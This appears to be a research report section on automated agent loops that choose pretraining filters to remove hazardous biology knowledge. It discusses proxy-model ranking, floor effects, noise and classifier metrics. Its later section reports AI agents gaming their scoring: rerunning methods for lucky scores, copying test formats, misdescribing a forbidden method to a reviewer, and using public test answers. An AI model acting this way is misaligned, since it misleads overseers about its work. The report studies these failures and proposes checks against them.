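*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match in method, though it searched for generally useful training text. AI agents wrote programs that select about 2.6% of a large web collection, and the system tested each program by training four 125-million-parameter models that differed only in their seed. Each program took about 40 minutes of chip time to test, so testing 200 would cost roughly $530 at $4 per chip-hour.

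The ranking of the candidates changed with model size. One program, which the agents found by optimising test scores, gave a higher text loss than random selection at 125 million parameters, a lower loss at 537 and 897 million, and no advantage at 1.3 billion. Another, which they found by minimising text loss, was slightly better than random selection at 125 million parameters but also had no advantage at 1.3 billion. Random selection was hard to beat because the collection had already been carefully curated.

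### Whether small models rank datasets correctly

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often results from small models correctly show which of two training datasets is better. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The datasets included well-known web collections and versions with different filtering, mixing and removal of duplicates. For each pair, the team checked whether the dataset that did better with small models also did better with the 1-billion-parameter models. They call the share of pairs where it did decision accuracy, which would be 50% by chance.

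Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. None of the eight methods tried for fitting a curve through several model sizes and extrapolating it gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. A loop can therefore train each candidate at a single small size.

The 80% is an average over very different tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, very small models ranked the datasets well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the rankings were little better than chance until the models were almost as large and as fully trained as the target. Three other tests gave no useful ranking until compute passed a certain level, after which decision accuracy rose steadily.

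Changing the score can lower that level. Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the average probability of the correct answer instead of by accuracy, while still predicting the large models' accuracy. Decision accuracy rose from about chance to 80% on two programming tests, but there was no such improvement on two mathematics tests. For several other tests, including MMLU, more than 80% of decisions based on the probability score were correct, using 0.01% of the target model's compute.

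This score could be misleading, however, in a loop that filters out hazardous knowledge. The total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, ranked the datasets about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect whether a model has been exposed to the subject at all. If so, a loop could lower the probability of correct answers by removing the subject's vocabulary without removing the facts.

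*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why some tests rank datasets better than others. It defines signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores among a group of models, and noise as the variation in one model's score over its last few saved copies. Both are divided by the average score. Across tests, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, but neither quantity alone predicted it well.

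A tester can calculate this ratio without training extra models, but it can mislead near a floor. If 25 models are all guessing, the highest and lowest scores will typically differ by about four standard errors, so a ratio of around 4 could mean that the test can't distinguish the models. Pure guessing could produce an even higher ratio, because successive copies of one model tend to make similar guesses, which lowers the measured noise.

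### Ranking below the accuracy floor

Text loss can sometimes rank datasets when accuracy is at chance. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally tracked those of the largest models closely, even though the small models used 175 times less compute. On HellaSwag and COPA, this relationship held even for small models whose accuracy was no better than guessing.

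The smallest models were less reliable on two of the six test sets: SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, and TriviaQA, which probably depends more than any of the others on recalling particular facts. The TriviaQA result therefore matters for hazardous knowledge. The ten datasets also differed greatly, and some came from a single source such as Wikipedia. But two versions of a hazard filter might differ in less than 1% of the text, which would make them much harder to rank.

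Training settings can also distort a ranking. Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings so that only the data differs. But *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* points out that a developer would tune a large model's settings to suit the chosen dataset. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. In one comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of a dataset and a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text.

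The paper's remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from 125-million-parameter models trained this way had a correlation of more than 0.95 with the ranking from tuned 1-billion-parameter models, where 1 means an identical order. In a comparison with a different large model, small models gave correlations below 0.75 at the usual learning rates and above 0.92 at lower ones. At such low learning rates, the ranking mainly reflects how similar the training text is to the test text.

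This remedy could help a loop find filters that leave less forget-domain text behind. It is a poor choice for exam questions or planted facts, because a model that changes so little at each step is even less likely to learn rare facts. It may also be less necessary for hazard filters, since the same learning rate probably suits two filters that differ in only a small part of the text.

### Common skills and rare facts

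All these studies mainly measure common skills, such as reading, everyday reasoning and school science, or loss on broad collections of text. Almost any large web dataset teaches these skills to some extent, so models of different sizes tend to benefit from similar text. Hazardous knowledge, however, includes rare facts that a small model may not learn at all. Gu and colleagues conclude from their biography experiments that a mixture of training text that is good for a large model may be bad for a small one, and vice versa.

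The same threshold effect can reverse the ranking of two filters when the model gets larger. In a hypothetical unfiltered corpus, each of 100 hazardous facts occurs 1,000 times per billion tokens. Filter A leaves 20 occurrences of each fact per billion tokens. Filter B removes every passage about 95 of the facts and none about the other five. A small model that needs 400 occurrences per billion tokens to learn a fact would learn none of the facts after filter A and five after filter B. With the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, a model 20 times larger needs only about 13 occurrences, so it would learn all 100 facts after filter A but still only five after filter B.

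| Filter | Facts the small model learns | Facts the large model learns |
|---|---|---|
| A: leaves a few passages about every fact | 0 | 100 |
| B: misses five facts completely | 5 | 5 |

A loop that tested only the small model would choose filter A, which removes none of the facts from the large model. Better measurement of the small model's knowledge wouldn't fix this, because filter A does reduce that knowledge. To catch the problem, the tester has to look at what the filter missed or train a larger model.

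The 80% decision accuracy on common skills may therefore not hold for hazard filters. Nobody has run an equivalent of *DataDecide* for them, with many filters and enough large models to check the rankings.

### How a floor rewards the loosest filter

A loop has to balance removing hazardous knowledge against preserving everything else. One simple score is accuracy in the retain domain minus accuracy in the forget domain. The table gives invented results for three candidate filters.

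| Filter | Small model: forget | Small model: retain | Small model: score | Large model: forget | Large model: retain | Large model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 40.0% | 15.0 | 55% | 65.0% | 10.0 |
| Loose | 25% | 39.8% | 14.8 | 50% | 64.8% | 14.8 |
| Strict | 25% | 39.0% | 14.0 | 30% | 64.0% | 34.0 |

Ranking the three candidate filters by their scores on small models puts them in exactly the wrong order. The small models score at the floor on hazardous knowledge, so only the retain score varies, and it is usually highest when the filter removes the least text. The loop would therefore improve its score by moving towards a filter that removes nothing.

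Setting a safety limit doesn't solve the problem. If the rule is to choose the least damaging filter with a forget-domain score below 27%, every candidate passes, including no filter. The loop would choose no filter and report a safe model with no loss of general knowledge.

In practice, a hazard filter may do so little damage that the retain score is flat too. Noise then chooses the winner.

### How noise produces a winner

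Suppose a loop tries 100 useless filters, and each produces a model that guesses independently on the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio. The scores average 25%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The lowest score is typically about 2.5 standard errors below the average, so the best filter looks about 3 points safer than the average one. This false gain grows with the number of filters and shrinks if the loop averages several models per filter.

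| Useless filters tried | Apparent advantage of the best, one model each | Apparent advantage of the best, four models each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |

Using a baseline that scores above chance doesn't remove this error. If the baseline and all 100 filtered models have a true accuracy of 30%, sampling noise will give the lowest-scoring filtered model a score of about 26.8%. Its filter will appear to have removed nearly two thirds of the baseline's margin above chance. Even if the models' results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, the lowest score would be about 2.3 points below the average.

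In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents could choose examples for fine-tuning a model that handles images and text. As a baseline, they fine-tuned models on ten random selections. These models averaged 31.9 points over eight tests, and the best scored 32.5. Since each agent also had ten attempts, the team sensibly compared the agents with the best random run. The strongest agent averaged 33.7, an advantage of 1.2 points. Its advantage would have been 1.8 points if they had compared it with the average random run.

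A lucky score can also misdirect the rest of the search, because the agent will tend to propose variations on the apparent winner. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes experiments that restart a loop from an earlier result, which the researchers chose in advance. If they had picked the result with the highest held-out accuracy, its score would probably have been partly luck, and later gains would have looked too small.

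### When a better classifier didn't make a better filter

A loop could avoid the floor by ranking filters on how accurately they sort labelled documents, without training any models. This also takes much less compute, but Anthropic's filtering experiment shows why it is risky.

Chen and colleagues compared six methods of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write some. The harmless ones were answers to ordinary science questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

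The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what to flag, which scored 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team scanned the text with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second stage.

After training, the small classifier alone gave a better trade-off between safety and science knowledge than the two-stage filter, which slightly raised the score on hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that written instructions may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do.

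A loop that ranked classifiers by F1 would have favoured Sonnet, yet adding Sonnet made the filter worse, even though the harmful documents came from the same set of questions that the team later used to test the models. The small rise could be noise, since the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. The result also doesn't show that Sonnet alone would have made a worse filter, because the team never tested that.

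F1 can also differ greatly between a labelled test set and real text. A classifier that catches 96% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.96 if the two kinds are equally common. If only 1% of documents are harmful, about 80% of its flags are wrong and its F1 falls to 0.32. A loop that uses classifier scores should therefore calculate them on a random, expert-labelled sample of real training documents. Measuring how much the missed documents matter would still require training models.

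### What AI agents have done in similar loops

AI agents can be very effective when the score measures something real. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. (A different team ran the filtering experiment.) Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, read its scores on three to five tests, and tried again.

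In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. The top method for each problem also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The team also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea, couldn't test and revise it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the agents' result is also biased upwards, because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The results on the unseen test are better evidence that the improvements were real.

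An earlier Anthropic project, *Automated alignment researchers*, gave humans more opportunity to compete with agents. Two researchers spent seven days trying to get a strong model to learn well from a weaker one's labels, and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weak labels. Agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't expected, and concluded that the main difficulty is shifting to designing tests that agents can optimise without overfitting.

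Chen, Wen and Kirchner looked for cheating in all 1,601 methods their agents submitted and found it in 39. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that copied the format of a test, or described a forbidden method misleadingly to get it past a reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

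That rate may be low partly because the agents couldn't see the test questions and a monitor checked their code before each run. Agents with more access cheated far more often in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven agents small prediction problems, each with a shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. The agents could read the public test answers but were told not to use them directly. Judges classified 57% of runs as cheating, and a warning against shortcuts reduced the rate by only about 6 points.

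One of the problems had no real pattern, so the correct response was to report that nothing worked. This is similar to a loop choosing a filter when scores are at the floor. Judges found cheating in 16% of these runs, a much lower rate than on the other problems. But agents often used the public answers to compare candidate models, and the judges didn't count this as cheating if the final solution scored near chance on hidden data.

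A loop can also waste effort without cheating. The agents that Kang and colleagues tested mostly made small changes to a method that already worked, such as adjusting the proportions of different sources or changing the random seed. In one ten-step search, they tried a new type of method in only two steps. Requiring agents to adapt published methods made them explore more widely and gave better results. An agent choosing a hazard filter might spend the whole search adjusting a classifier's threshold when the problem is that the classifier can't recognise lecture transcripts.

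Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that fails to improve one test scores zero overall. A similar score could stop an automated loop from choosing the loosest filter. The loop would multiply the share of hazardous knowledge removed by the share of other knowledge preserved, so a filter that removes nothing would score zero however well it preserves biology. This works only if the baseline is well above the floor.

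### Deciding whether to accept the loop's choice

A developer can reduce these risks by fixing the checks before the search begins and keeping them out of the agent's control.

1. Check the baseline before any score counts. The developer trains several unfiltered models with different seeds and confirms that they score far enough above chance for the test to detect a useful effect. If they don't, the program reports that it can't rank the filters and stops. It should also enter a few unfiltered models as ordinary candidates. If any of them ranks near the top for safety, the scores are mostly noise.

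Software can enforce this rule, so it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. But the developer has to choose the model size and test in advance, because an agent that can keep changing them will eventually find a baseline that passes by luck.

2. Test the scoring with planted facts. The developer trains models on text containing 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the planted copies, to imitate filters of known quality. The loop's scoring program should put the four models in the right order. Random scores would do so only once in 24 attempts.

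Passing the planted-fact test is good evidence that the scoring works for facts about as common as the planted ones, but not that the loop can find a filter that recognises hazardous text. The agent shouldn't see the planted documents, because it could learn to filter out their invented names.

3. Retest the finalists with fresh seeds and unseen questions. The developer sets aside half the questions before the search, then trains perhaps four new models for each of the best five filters. Using the other half of WMDP-Bio, four filtered models and four baselines can reliably detect a drop of about 3.4 points near chance. During the search, the program should average repeated runs of the same filter instead of keeping the best one, so that resubmitting it brings no advantage.

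A filter that wins again is much less likely to have won by luck. Some bias remains, because the best of five equally good finalists would still look about 1 point safer than their average. The unseen questions also come from the same test, so they can share its shortcuts and gaps. If the developer sends the agent back to improve a filter after seeing these results, the questions are no longer unseen and the next round needs new ones.

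4. Look for agreement between different kinds of probe. Cloze scores, calibrated text loss and a recovery test can all be wrong, but they tend to be wrong for different reasons. The loop should optimise only some of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that methods developed against a single test didn't generalise. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their models through the prompt, by adding worked examples and by searching for text that would draw out the right answers. Their filtered models resisted these attacks, especially under cloze scoring, which supports the other evidence that the knowledge was missing.

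If the probes disagree, the developer should find out why before choosing a filter. Agreement is stronger evidence, but removing a subject's vocabulary could affect all three probes, and at a true floor they can agree because none of the models has learned the subject.

5. Confirm the choice at a size where the baseline has the knowledge. For WMDP-Bio, this could mean training 6.9-billion-parameter models at about $63,000 each. The developer needs an unfiltered baseline, the loop's choice and a simple alternative such as a keyword blocklist. Without the blocklist, the developer could learn that the chosen filter works but not whether the search improved on an obvious option. Two of the three models may already exist if the developer uses the same text and training settings as O'Brien and colleagues, who released theirs.

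This is the only stage that directly tests whether the ranking from the small models holds at a larger size. It takes far more compute than the search, but skipping it is risky because the programs that Meng and colleagues found had lost their advantage in text loss by 1.3 billion parameters. If the order changes at the larger size, the developer should discard the loop's ranking, even if its winner still removes some knowledge. If the order holds, the developer has good reason to prefer the winning filter at that size, though a still larger model may learn from text that the filter missed.
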